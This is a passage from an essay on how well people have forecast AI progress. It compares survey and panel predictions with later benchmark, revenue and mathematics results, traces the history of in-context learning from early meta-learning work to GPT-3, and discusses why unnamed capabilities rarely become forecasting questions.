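| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Four questions are a small sample, and three of them depend on the same kind of language model. But the experts' advantage on these four is large, whereas the two groups were about equally accurate when FRI counted all 38 questions.

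The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

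### A good year for benchmark forecasts

The most accurate benchmark forecasts came from a survey about 2025. AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most had worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the results.

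| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

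Many respondents were forecasting from a much higher base than the starting scores, because OpenAI's model o3 raised the FrontierMath record to 24% and the SWE-bench record to 71.7% around the time of the survey. They still had to judge how fast scores would rise from there, and on most of the benchmarks they judged it well. For Cybench, some respondents thought labs would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

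Respondents did worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue (the current rate of income over a full year) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple each year, and even tripling Epoch AI's figure gives only $19.2 billion, because revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

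The same people overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

### LEAP and the forecasts for 2026

FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month, with members of the public for comparison. Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers see who changes their mind and who turns out to be right. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

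Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025, and some of the panel's forecasts failed within weeks. The median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

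As one reader pointed out, however, this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, three different problems in all. The new model therefore added two problems to those that AI models had already solved, a much smaller gain than the jump in the record suggests.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of forecasts by himself and others. As a LEAP panellist more optimistic than most, he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they passed that by July. By May, the length of task AI could complete had also nearly reached LEAP's forecasts for the end of the year,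 according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. He suggests that what these leaders predicted would take six months usually took six to 18. His review is informal, and he chose which forecasts to include. He also notes that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, a success that the benchmark results can obscure.

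### The largest miss

Forecasters did worst on research mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected it to take 27 years, or until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054. After a year of rapid progress, the expected date had, if anything, moved back.

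LEAP's experts were more optimistic, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of a solution that year. AI then solved two Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

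One failed 5% forecast proves little, but these forecasts came from different groups over several years and missed in the same direction. Todd says he was wrong because he expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Many people probably shared that assumption. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

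### What separates hits from misses

Shorter lead times did not reliably make forecasts more accurate. The forecast for MATH covered less than a year and was badly wrong, while the 2016 researchers looked more than five years ahead and got the overall pace about right. Prieto also found no link between accuracy and lead time, though he mostly compared periods of under a year with periods of about two years.

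Recent data seem to help more. Forecasters predicting FrontierMath scores for 2025 had just seen o3's results, and their median was within one point. Those who forecast MATH in 2021 had little data beyond a few low scores. But forecasters do not always use a trend when they have one. Todd writes that in early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. And a trend does not help when growth speeds up, as AI revenue growth did in 2025.

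Knowing about AI helps people answer AI questions, but the researchers who said 2054 had that knowledge too. Steinhardt thinks effort may matter. His poor impression of experts in 2022 came from hallway conversations, while the experts who did well the next year had written down careful predictions with some money at stake. The 2016 survey, by comparison, took about 12 minutes. People who volunteer for forecasting contests may also follow AI more closely than the average researcher.

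Forecast errors varied most consistently by subject. From 2016 onward, forecasters mostly expected progress in language, code and mathematics later than it came, and progress in robotics and games sooner. Planned Obsolescence's ten forecasts for 2026 fit part of this pattern. By August, AI was well ahead of the blog's predictions in mathematics, a little ahead in playing and designing games, and about on schedule in making videos and organising events. It was still nowhere near able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. According to the post, tasks that are easy to specify make good forecasting questions but are also disproportionately easy for AI. If so, a record built from such tasks will make forecasters look more pessimistic about AI as a whole than they were.

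These misses were not independent, because one large language model can do four of the six tasks that arrived early in Levermore's scoring: writing Python, answering two kinds of difficult question and explaining game moves. The survey's 32 milestones are therefore weaker evidence of forecasting skill than 32 independent tests would be.

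## How in-context learning arrived, and who expected it

In-context learning, which lets one language model attempt many tasks, is an idea much older than GPT-3. By 1990, researchers were describing networks that could learn something new while their weights stayed fixed. AI researchers in the 2010s already had the concept, or most of it, so there must be another reason they didn't forecast that language models would learn this way.

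### Learning with fixed weights

In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (2001), Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell trained small recurrent networks to learn mathematical functions from examples. Signals in a recurrent network loop back through it, carrying information from one step to the next.

One experiment used the 16 functions that turn two true-or-false inputs into one true-or-false output, such as AND and OR. The researchers picked a function at random, gave the network 256 random inputs, and repeated this 100 times. With each input, the network also received the correct answer to the previous one. Training adjusted the weights slowly across all these functions. Afterwards, the network needed about ten examples to get a function right, and it kept track of them in the signals it fed back to itself. A larger network learned quadratic functions from about 30 examples.

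The researchers then found that the first network stored a separate four-part code for each of the 16 functions, so it was selecting from functions it had already learned. People have since suspected the same of GPT-3, which may recognise a task in its prompt more often than it learns a new one.

Younger and colleagues thought any recurrent network could in principle learn to learn if it was trained on many functions instead of one. This is close to the usual explanation of GPT-3, except that they built their collection of functions by hand. Brown and colleagues suggest that ordinary text contains a "natural" broad distribution of tasks, so a model that only predicts text also gets this varied training. Younger and the same two colleagues described their experiments more fully in a second 2001 paper, *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent*, which Brown and colleagues cite as a forerunner.

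Interest in what was by then usually called meta-learning grew quickly around 2016. In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues applied it to learning by trial and error. Some of their tests used simulated slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. With five machines and ten pulls, random choices won 5.0 times on average and the trained network won 6.7 times, matching the best method designed by people. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won 439 times and the best of those methods won 464. The researchers also trained a network to find targets in mazes it had never seen. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the weights as collecting general knowledge slowly while the network's internal state adapts quickly to the task at hand.

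Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) at DeepMind came even closer to combining this idea with language. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, they built a network that could sort images into classes it had never seen, given one labelled example of each and no further training. They also gave it a language task, in which it saw five sentences, each missing a different word, and had to work out which of the five words was also missing from a sixth. It scored 32.4% with one example sentence per word and 38.2% with three, compared with 20% for guessing.

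For comparison, Vinyals and colleagues used an ordinary language model to choose which of the five words fitted best. It scored 72.8%, which they treated as an upper bound because the model had seen all the words in training. They proposed combining the two kinds of system in future, but didn't test whether a language model could learn a task from examples in its input text.

Their main conclusion was that a network gets much better at learning from single examples if it is trained to do exactly that. Anyone who accepted this would have expected fast learning to come from specially designed training, and would have had little reason to look for it in a program that predicts the next word.

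### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2 was the first strong hint. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to predict web text, then tested it on tasks it had not been trained for. It set records on seven of eight text-prediction tests but was still weak on most practical tasks. Brown and colleagues note that it answered only 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and scored more than 35 points below the best system as of 2020 on a test of conversation about a passage.

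Radford and colleagues nevertheless called their findings a "promising path" towards systems that learn tasks from demonstrations occurring naturally in text. They also reported that GPT-2 still underfit its training text, which suggested that a bigger model would predict it better. So in 2019 they had published an expectation that next-word prediction could lead to broad ability, but without a date or threshold. The survey of AI researchers that began late that year included no question about it.

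GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2 but was over a hundred times larger. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million weights to 175 billion, each on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 60% of the training text came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest came from a more selective collection of web pages, books and Wikipedia. A prompt could hold up to 2,048 tokens, which limited how many examples would fit.

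"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" made "in-context learning" the standard term for a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. The paper tested this ability by giving the largest model no examples, one example, or as many as were useful.

| Task | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
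| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Analogies from old SAT exams | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The stray-symbol and rotated-letter tasks are the best evidence that GPT-3 learned from the prompt. Brown and colleagues invented them because people rarely write text like this, though they could not rule out that the training text contained something similar. The model could hardly do the tasks from an instruction alone. Trivia is weaker evidence, because the facts must come from training and the examples mostly show the model what form the answer should take.

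Larger models also made better use of examples. On LAMBADA, putting examples in the prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised the largest model's by 10%. A researcher with only small models could reasonably have concluded that examples in a prompt reduce accuracy.

People who doubted that scale would help had also often cited this test, LAMBADA. Doubling the size of the best language models had recently improved the record by only 1.5%. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, whom Brown and colleagues quote, concluded in 2020 that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". The largest GPT-3 model then beat the record by more than 18 points. But a GPT-3 model with only 2.7 billion weights also beat the old record holder, which had 17 billion, when it was given examples in its prompt. Some of the progress the doubters had missed could therefore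 be achieved by changing the prompt, without a larger model.

### A quiet reception

The GPT-3 paper came out on 28 May 2020 "to no fanfare", and most readers found it disappointing, according to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later. Their disappointment was reasonable by the usual measures. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per test, while the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. On one test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance.

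GPT-3 was unusual because one unchanged model could compete on all the tests. It used a few dozen examples, while the fine-tuned systems had thousands for each test. But GPT-3 was very expensive and mostly came second, so people who judged AI by its best score on each task could easily overlook in-context learning, even after it existed and had a name.

OpenAI's own expectations are harder to establish. Brown and colleagues present their work as a test of the hypothesis that in-context learning would improve strongly with scale, but they wrote the paper after they had the results, so it can't show how confident they were beforehand. Bowman (2023) writes in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that GPT-3's ability to learn practical tasks from a few examples "appears to have been discovered only after it was trained". But the GPT-3 paper's list of contributions credits Alec Radford,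 the lead author of the GPT-2 paper, with first demonstrating few-shot learning in language models.

These accounts are compatible if the team had seen a weak form of the ability earlier and learned how useful it could be only from GPT-3. That seems the most likely history, but the list of contributions includes no dates.

### People who expected generality from scale

Some people had long expected more computing power to lead to broadly capable AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec was one of the first to predict when. Decades before GPT-3, he compared trends in the price of computing with estimates of how much computation brains perform. According to the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, projections like his implied that hardware for insect-level systems would be cheap enough in the 2010s, and that the first systems somewhat below human level would be feasible in the 2020s.

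Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a more exact forecast at the end of 2011, when he wrote on his blog that the most likely year for human-level AI was 2025 and that his average estimate was 2028. Both forecasts predate GPT-2 by many years, and both look much better now than the 2016 survey's median for machines that outperform people at everything. But neither included the idea that a machine would learn new tasks from a prompt, or that it would acquire that ability by predicting text.

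Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published "The Bitter Lesson" in March 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2. He argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. The essay advises researchers on where to put their effort and gives no dates or probabilities. It recommends search and learning without singling out language models.

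Staff at OpenAI made the most important bet. Brown and colleagues describe Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist at the time, as "an early advocate" of scaling models of this type, and credit Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting early that a very large model would keep improving. They wrote this after the fact, but part of the prediction was public in advance. Early in 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and others published scaling laws for language models, and the loss of the GPT-3 models stayed close to those laws as computation increased another hundredfold.

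The forecast was precise and came true, but it covered only loss. Kaplan and McCandlish also showed that larger models learn more quickly from their prompts, but that result appears in the GPT-3 paper itself.

The writer Gwern Branwen, the best-known advocate of the scaling view outside the laboratories, argues in *The scaling hypothesis* (2020) that simple networks will become more and more intelligent if developers make them large enough and train them on varied enough data. Bibliographies date the essay to 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper appeared, so it is a reaction to GPT-3, although people often cite it as an early prediction. Branwen has since revised it, and it now mentions later events.

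Someone could be right about scaling and still forecast its consequences poorly, as Branwen did. He says GPT-3 surprised him. He had expected a model closer to 100 billion weights, and recent results from other large models had made him think that the gains from scale were beginning to shrink. He asks in his essay how anyone could predict which abilities will emerge when. He also thought that few organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. Ganguli and colleagues describe how, within two years, many institutions were building large models of their own, including DeepMind, Google and several Asian companies.

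### Did forecasters miss it, or did surveys ask the wrong people?

This record could mean that AI forecasters as a group failed to predict general ability, or that some people predicted it but the surveys mostly reached researchers who disagreed with them.

The second reading has some support. Grace and colleagues report that 82% of their respondents worked in academia, while GPT-3 came from a company with far more computing power than a university group could usually afford. Doubts about scale were also common among language specialists, even after GPT-3. Bowman cites a spring 2022 survey in which 51% of language-technology researchers agreed that some important problems would need expert-designed structure, such as grammar rules or symbolic systems. The share was probably higher in 2016, before GPT-3 existed.

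The 2016 survey had no place for respondents to predict that one model would learn both translation and essay writing from its prompt. Polling believers in scale instead might have produced earlier dates for each task, but it would not have recorded that prediction.

They also probably would not have written it. Sutskever is the most telling case, because he co-wrote the 2016 *RL²* paper and the papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He knew that a network could learn new tasks without changing its weights, and he believed in scaling up models that predict data. He was as well placed as anyone to combine these ideas in a dated forecast, but no well-known public forecast of his from before GPT-2 does so. He may have made one privately.

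Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, whom Branwen quotes, came close to stating a general rule. His team had been surprised to find networks learning to learn, and he came to think that this "just happens" to any system that has memory and learns from rewards on a series of related tasks. A forecaster who accepted this rule, and also noticed that the web is full of related tasks, could have suspected that language models would also learn to learn. But the forecaster would have needed both steps, and would have had to extend the rule beyond learning from rewards.

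The compute-based forecasters deserve less credit for predicting in-context learning than people sometimes give them. Moravec's category of "sub-human systems" is so broad that nearly any useful AI of the 2020s would fit. Legg's forecast has a date and a probability distribution, but its Brier score would depend on what counts as human level. Neither forecast would have been counted wrong if GPT-3 had failed to learn from its prompt. Selection may also make these forecasters look better than they were, because people remember the early believers in the approach that won and forget those who were just as confident about something else.

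A forecast that is hard to score can still be useful. Someone who believed Moravec or Legg in 2015 would have expected surprisingly capable general systems in the 2020s, and would have been better prepared than someone who relied on the survey's dates for separate tasks. On balance, a minority got the direction right, but almost nobody predicted in-context learning until GPT-2 showed a weak version of it.

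Specific forecasts followed soon after GPT-3, which made them possible by giving people a model to measure and argue about. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used the published scores of the eight GPT-3 models to project how larger ones would do on the same benchmarks. *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that larger models would be useful but no "smarter" than GPT-3 in any important way, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. The mathematical results of 2026 have shown the prediction about abstract reasoning to be wrong.

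### Step-by-step reasoning and tool use

Step-by-step reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, is a more extreme case of the same pattern. According to Bowman, GPT-3 had been in wide public use for several months before researchers found that it could do this and that doing so improved its answers to hard problems. Neither forecasters nor the people who had built the model and were selling access to it had asked whether it could.

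Ganguli and colleagues explain that a language model accepts any text as input, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody types something that brings it out. Their example is *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-play. With the right inputs, players got the model to discuss any subject they liked. A forecast about such a model has to allow for what users will try as well as what developers will build.

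Tool use fits the pattern less well. Developers deliberately connected language models to search engines and other software from about 2021, rather than discovering the ability in a finished model. The 2016 survey also included two tasks similar to tool use, both about answering factual questions from the internet, which respondents expected in about seven and ten years.

But those tasks named one tool and one use for it. They did not cover a model that reads the description of an unfamiliar program and works out how to use it. Their wording also implied that a system would need to look up the answers. GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2% of the TriviaQA questions from its weights alone, slightly more than the 68.0% that a fine-tuned system answered by searching a large store of text.

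## Why an unnamed capability rarely becomes a question

Long before 2016, researchers had described networks that learn with fixed weights, and a few people expected general ability to come from scale. But nobody seems to have published a forecasting question with a set date that combined the two ideas. One reason is how people turn ideas into forecasting questions.

Suppose someone in 2016 had wanted to ask when a single program would be able to do new text tasks after seeing a few examples. They could have stated the question in one sentence, but getting it published and scored would have required clear resolution criteria, a test, some past data, a date within a few years and preferably a short name. These requirements are reasonable, yet every one of them would have been hard to meet for this question.

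### From an idea to a published question

The author would first have had to decide which tasks count as new, how many the program must do, and how well. If "new" means that the task never appeared in the training text, someone has to search that text for it, and the company that owns the text may not share it. At Metaculus, volunteer moderators review questions before publication, and the platform normally rejects any that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. In that time, staff could check whether a program has won the World Series of Poker, but they could not search billions of words for near-copies of a task. The platform makes exceptions for important questions. Under such a rule, the author in 2016 would have had to persuade the moderators that this question was important enough.

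Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, describes two ways to handle an imprecise idea, and likes neither. Question writers can leave the idea loose and accept that forecasters will answer slightly different questions, or they can put a lot of work into defining it. Sempere adds that combining several overlapping questions into an index makes this easier, but takes more resources and leaves some ideas ambiguous. Even ideas that sound precise may need careful definition. Computing power per dollar, for example, depends on how many bits of precision a calculation must have, and on what counts as spending when a chipmaker invests in a company that uses the money to buy its chips.

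In 2016 the author had no standard test to borrow for whether one program could pick up many different text tasks, because researchers mostly build tests for abilities they are already working on. The EFF notebook's section on learning to learn had headings without metrics, and the GPT-3 team had to invent some of its own tasks four years later. A question can also fail because the source it names doesn't have the answer. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert's check of 100 questions, three of which had to be thrown out for lack of data. For two of those three, the named sources didn't publish the figure the question asked about.

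Forecasters also like to have a trend to extend. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extending trends works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some degree, and badly for tasks it can't do at all. Erdil's example is a table of what AI could do, from a 2016 magazine article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. Someone who extended it would have predicted better performance on the tasks it listed.

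This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers in the 2016 survey did give dates for question answering, programming and mathematics. They had no good trend for some of these, but everyone knows what it means for a person to do them. Missing data is a bigger obstacle when forecasters have no familiar human version of the ability to use in place of a trend.

The same habit affects economic forecasts. Erdil reconstructs economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of how much AI will add to output over ten years. About 20% of work is exposed to language models, 23% of that would be worth automating, and automation would cut the cost of each such task by about 15%. The total gain is about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's own 0.7%. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models. But tasks outside the 20% add nothing to the total, so the method assumes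 that no important new ability will appear.

The question's author would then have had to set a date. An appendix to Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda, recommends forecasting targets that might or might not be reached soon, because people learn little from a set of targets that all have less than a 1% chance of being reached. In 2016 many researchers would probably have given a text predictor that learns new tasks odds that low. The appendix makes an exception for a long shot that one person considers much likelier than everyone else does, which would have covered a question written by a believer in scale.

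Finally, the 2016 survey team's rule about short labels kept the Python task and all three question-answering tasks out of its main chart, along with the fast-learning tasks, according to the full list at the back of Grace and colleagues' paper. Levermore later counted these four among the ten milestones that AI had met by early 2023. People who looked only at the chart therefore saw StarCraft and laundry folding, but not some of the first tasks that language models would take over.

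Bosse and colleagues automated most of this process, so we can count the questions that drop out. Their AI agents read 2,000 news articles and 500 forecasts of company revenue, and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents graded the drafts, and a question was kept only if it got the top grade for quality, clarity and how easily an agent could resolve it. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, about 11% of the drafts.

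This strictness had benefits: the team estimates that about 4% of its questions were too flawed to resolve, against about 8% on Metaculus. The team treated relevance to decisions as secondary, which makes sense because it wanted a fair test for AI forecasters. But none of the 12 topics in the final set is AI, and the only one about technology is commercial space launches, though a few AI questions may fall under other headings. The team attributes this to starting from the news. When it tried working without starting texts, language models tended to propose topics too broad for a precise question, a problem human question writers also have with general ability.

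### Rigour and relevance

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance that explains much of this. A question is rigorous if events will settle it soon and beyond dispute, and relevant if the answer would change what people ought to do about something important. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070 is a highly relevant question, but forecasts about it can't be scored until it is too late to use them. Whether AI will pass a certain score on a benchmark next year is a rigorous question, but people can dispute its connection to catastrophe.

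The conflict arises even when questions are well written, because important outcomes usually have many parts and take years to unfold, which makes them hard to define and slow to resolve. Events that a stranger can check next year are usually minor.

Organisers of forecasting contests have to score the answers, so they tend to favour rigorous questions. Sempere lists the first three questions in Metaculus' AI progress tournament, which were about the number of papers on language processing, software's share of US GDP, and how well graphics chips perform for their price. Sempere doubts that anyone was waiting for these answers to make a decision, but admits that questions closer to a decision, such as whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, might also be worse forecasting questions.

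*AI Governance* describes what makes a target relevant. Let *E* mean that an important development has happened or is close, and *Y* that AI has reached the target. Ideally, P(*Y* | *E*) and P(not *Y* | not *E*) would both be near 1, so that AI reaches the target when the development has happened or is close, and not otherwise. If the development is general ability with language, beating the best StarCraft players is a poor target by both measures. Language models became broadly capable while the StarCraft milestone was, on a strict reading, still unmet. A program built only for StarCraft could also have met it even if nobody had ever trained a large language model.

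Karger and colleagues want contests to include both kinds of question, with short-term ones serving as early warnings of long-term outcomes. Somebody still has to think of the short-term questions, and the team concedes that it has no objective way to ensure that informed observers choose well from the "vast universe of possibilities". Its own example of an informative AI question is whether AI will score above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030. So even people trying to avoid trivial questions chose a named benchmark when they needed a question they could resolve.

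### Questions about every task at once

Questions about human-level AI cover all the abilities that matter together, so no one has to name them. But the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when machines would outdo people at every task, and the rest when machines would outdo people at every occupation. Researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years for tasks and within 122 years for occupations. The date for tasks shouldn't be the earlier one, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job.

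Those figures come from averaging fitted curves. The plain medians published by AI Impacts show the same contradiction:

| What machines can do | Years until 50% likely | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 40 | 10% |
| The job of AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| Every job | 90 | 0.01% |

The typical respondent expected machines to do everything ten years before they could do AI research. For the 20-year forecasts, changing "tasks" to "jobs" lowered the probability by a factor of a thousand.

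One likely cause is that respondents who got the jobs version had to think first about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Thinking about a specific job brings its obstacles to mind, while "every task" may just call up a general feeling about how fast AI is moving. If so, the answers to the two questions come from different ways of thinking, and it isn't obvious which is better.

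The format of the question also affected the forecasts. When asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, survey respondents gave a median answer of 40 years away. When asked for the probability of this within 40 years, they gave a median of 30%, rather than the 50% that would match the first answer.

These effects are large even compared with real differences of opinion. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. That 44-year gap got a lot of attention, but the gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for jobs was 77 years.

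The problem remained after seven years of progress. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the dates from the 2023 survey as 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs. The two versions also differed in other ways. For example, only the tasks version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but it is hard to see how that could account for a gap of 69 years.

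Most readers see only one of these dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave either date. Six of them gave only the date for tasks, and none gave only the date for jobs. His solution is to pool the answers, which gives a median of 2073. This stops people from picking the date they like, but few respondents can have had 2073 in mind. Adamczewski also mentions a stricter view, that expert opinion on this question is unstable or undefined, which is hard to dismiss because the wording effects are so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats combining forecasts based on different definitions as an open problem.

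Wording affects named tasks as well, but less consistently. Levermore compared the two formats for ten of the 2016 milestones. Asking for a probability instead of a year led to later forecasts for five, earlier forecasts for two, and no change for three. Respondents can picture a named task, such as a robot folding laundry, which gave question writers a good reason to prefer such tasks.

### Only some forecasts get a score

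We can judge how well people forecast AI only from questions that someone asked, that had clear enough criteria, and that have come due. The 2016 survey focused largely on general AI, but in 2023 its median date for general AI was still decades away, and Levermore scored only the narrow tasks. The researchers' respectable Brier score of 0.21 therefore covers only those tasks, the part of the survey most like a question about StarCraft. Levermore warns that people who forecast such questions well may not do as well on long-term ones, and there is little evidence either way.

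This selection hides misses that no question covered, but it can also make forecasters look worse than they were. Someone who told friends in 2015 that large networks would be surprisingly versatile gets no credit, because no question recorded the prediction.

Scoring can reward forecasters for ignoring rare events. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or some other catastrophe. A forecaster who says 2% every year is right, while one who says 0% is badly wrong. But in every year without a catastrophe, the first scores 0.0004 and the second scores a perfect 0, where lower is better. There is a 55% chance of 30 years without a catastrophe, in which case the second forecaster ends up with the better record. Sempere worries that people who train on short-term questions learn that things usually change less than expected, and apply this to long-term questions about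 AI, where it may be wrong.

This kind of selection is hard to correct afterwards. Researchers can add more years of data as forecast dates pass, but they can't find out what respondents in 2016 would have said about an ability the survey didn't mention.

### Predicting an idea before anyone has it

The obstacles so far have been practical, and a determined question writer might have got round them. Some philosophers have argued that there is a deeper one. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper reasoned that nobody can predict scientifically how knowledge will grow, because working out a future discovery today would mean making it today. Since the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, he concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either. AI also depends on discoveries, so the argument seems to apply to it.

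Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that nobody can predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to contain the concept. He illustrated this with a story set in the Old Stone Age, in which one person predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. Another asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because it has just been invented.

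The story works because anyone who can describe a wheel can nearly build one. With AI, people can describe an invention while still being very far from able to build it. Younger and colleagues had small networks learning with fixed weights by 2001, but that didn't show anyone how to build GPT-3. Likewise, mathematicians could state the Riemann hypothesis and bet on when someone would prove it, even though predicting the full proof would have meant producing it.

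The Stone Age forecaster could also have described what the invention would do. The prediction "Within ten years, one person will be able to move a stone that now takes four" doesn't mention a rim or hub, and anyone with a heavy stone can check it. Similarly, a forecaster in 2016 could have predicted that a program would do unfamiliar text tasks after seeing a few examples of each. The forecaster wouldn't have needed to know what kind of network the program would use, or that training it to predict text would produce this ability.

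Popper accepted that some forecasting could work. Economists, for instance, could test a theory by predicting what would happen under certain conditions. And giving a 30% chance that somebody will find a way to do something is a much weaker claim than saying how they will do it.

The argument does hold in some cases. In 1700 nobody could have asked when machines would write good computer programs, because the question requires the idea of a program. Some abilities of future AI systems may also depend on ideas we don't have yet, so we can't give examples of them. But in 2016 people could easily have described the effects of in-context learning in the vocabulary of the time. They could also have described step-by-step reasoning, which maths teachers already asked for when they told students to show their working.

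People lacked a reason to choose those descriptions. A machine might one day do countless things, and most aren't worth a question. The Stone Age forecaster could just as well have asked when someone would make a stone float. Popper and MacIntyre explain why nobody could have written down the design of GPT-3 in 2016, but not why nobody asked about its effects. Better explanations for that are the practical obstacles and the common belief that fast learning would need specially designed training.

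### Probability for what is not on the list

A forecaster who accepts that the list is missing some important abilities may want to allow for them. This is awkward in the usual Bayesian approach, which starts with a complete set of possibilities whose probabilities add up to 1. New evidence moves probability between these possibilities but can't add a new one. Sempere thinks that in AI the true hypothesis is often one nobody has considered, and points out that most observers, including researchers who worked full-time on the dangers of AI, failed to foresee the rise of language models.

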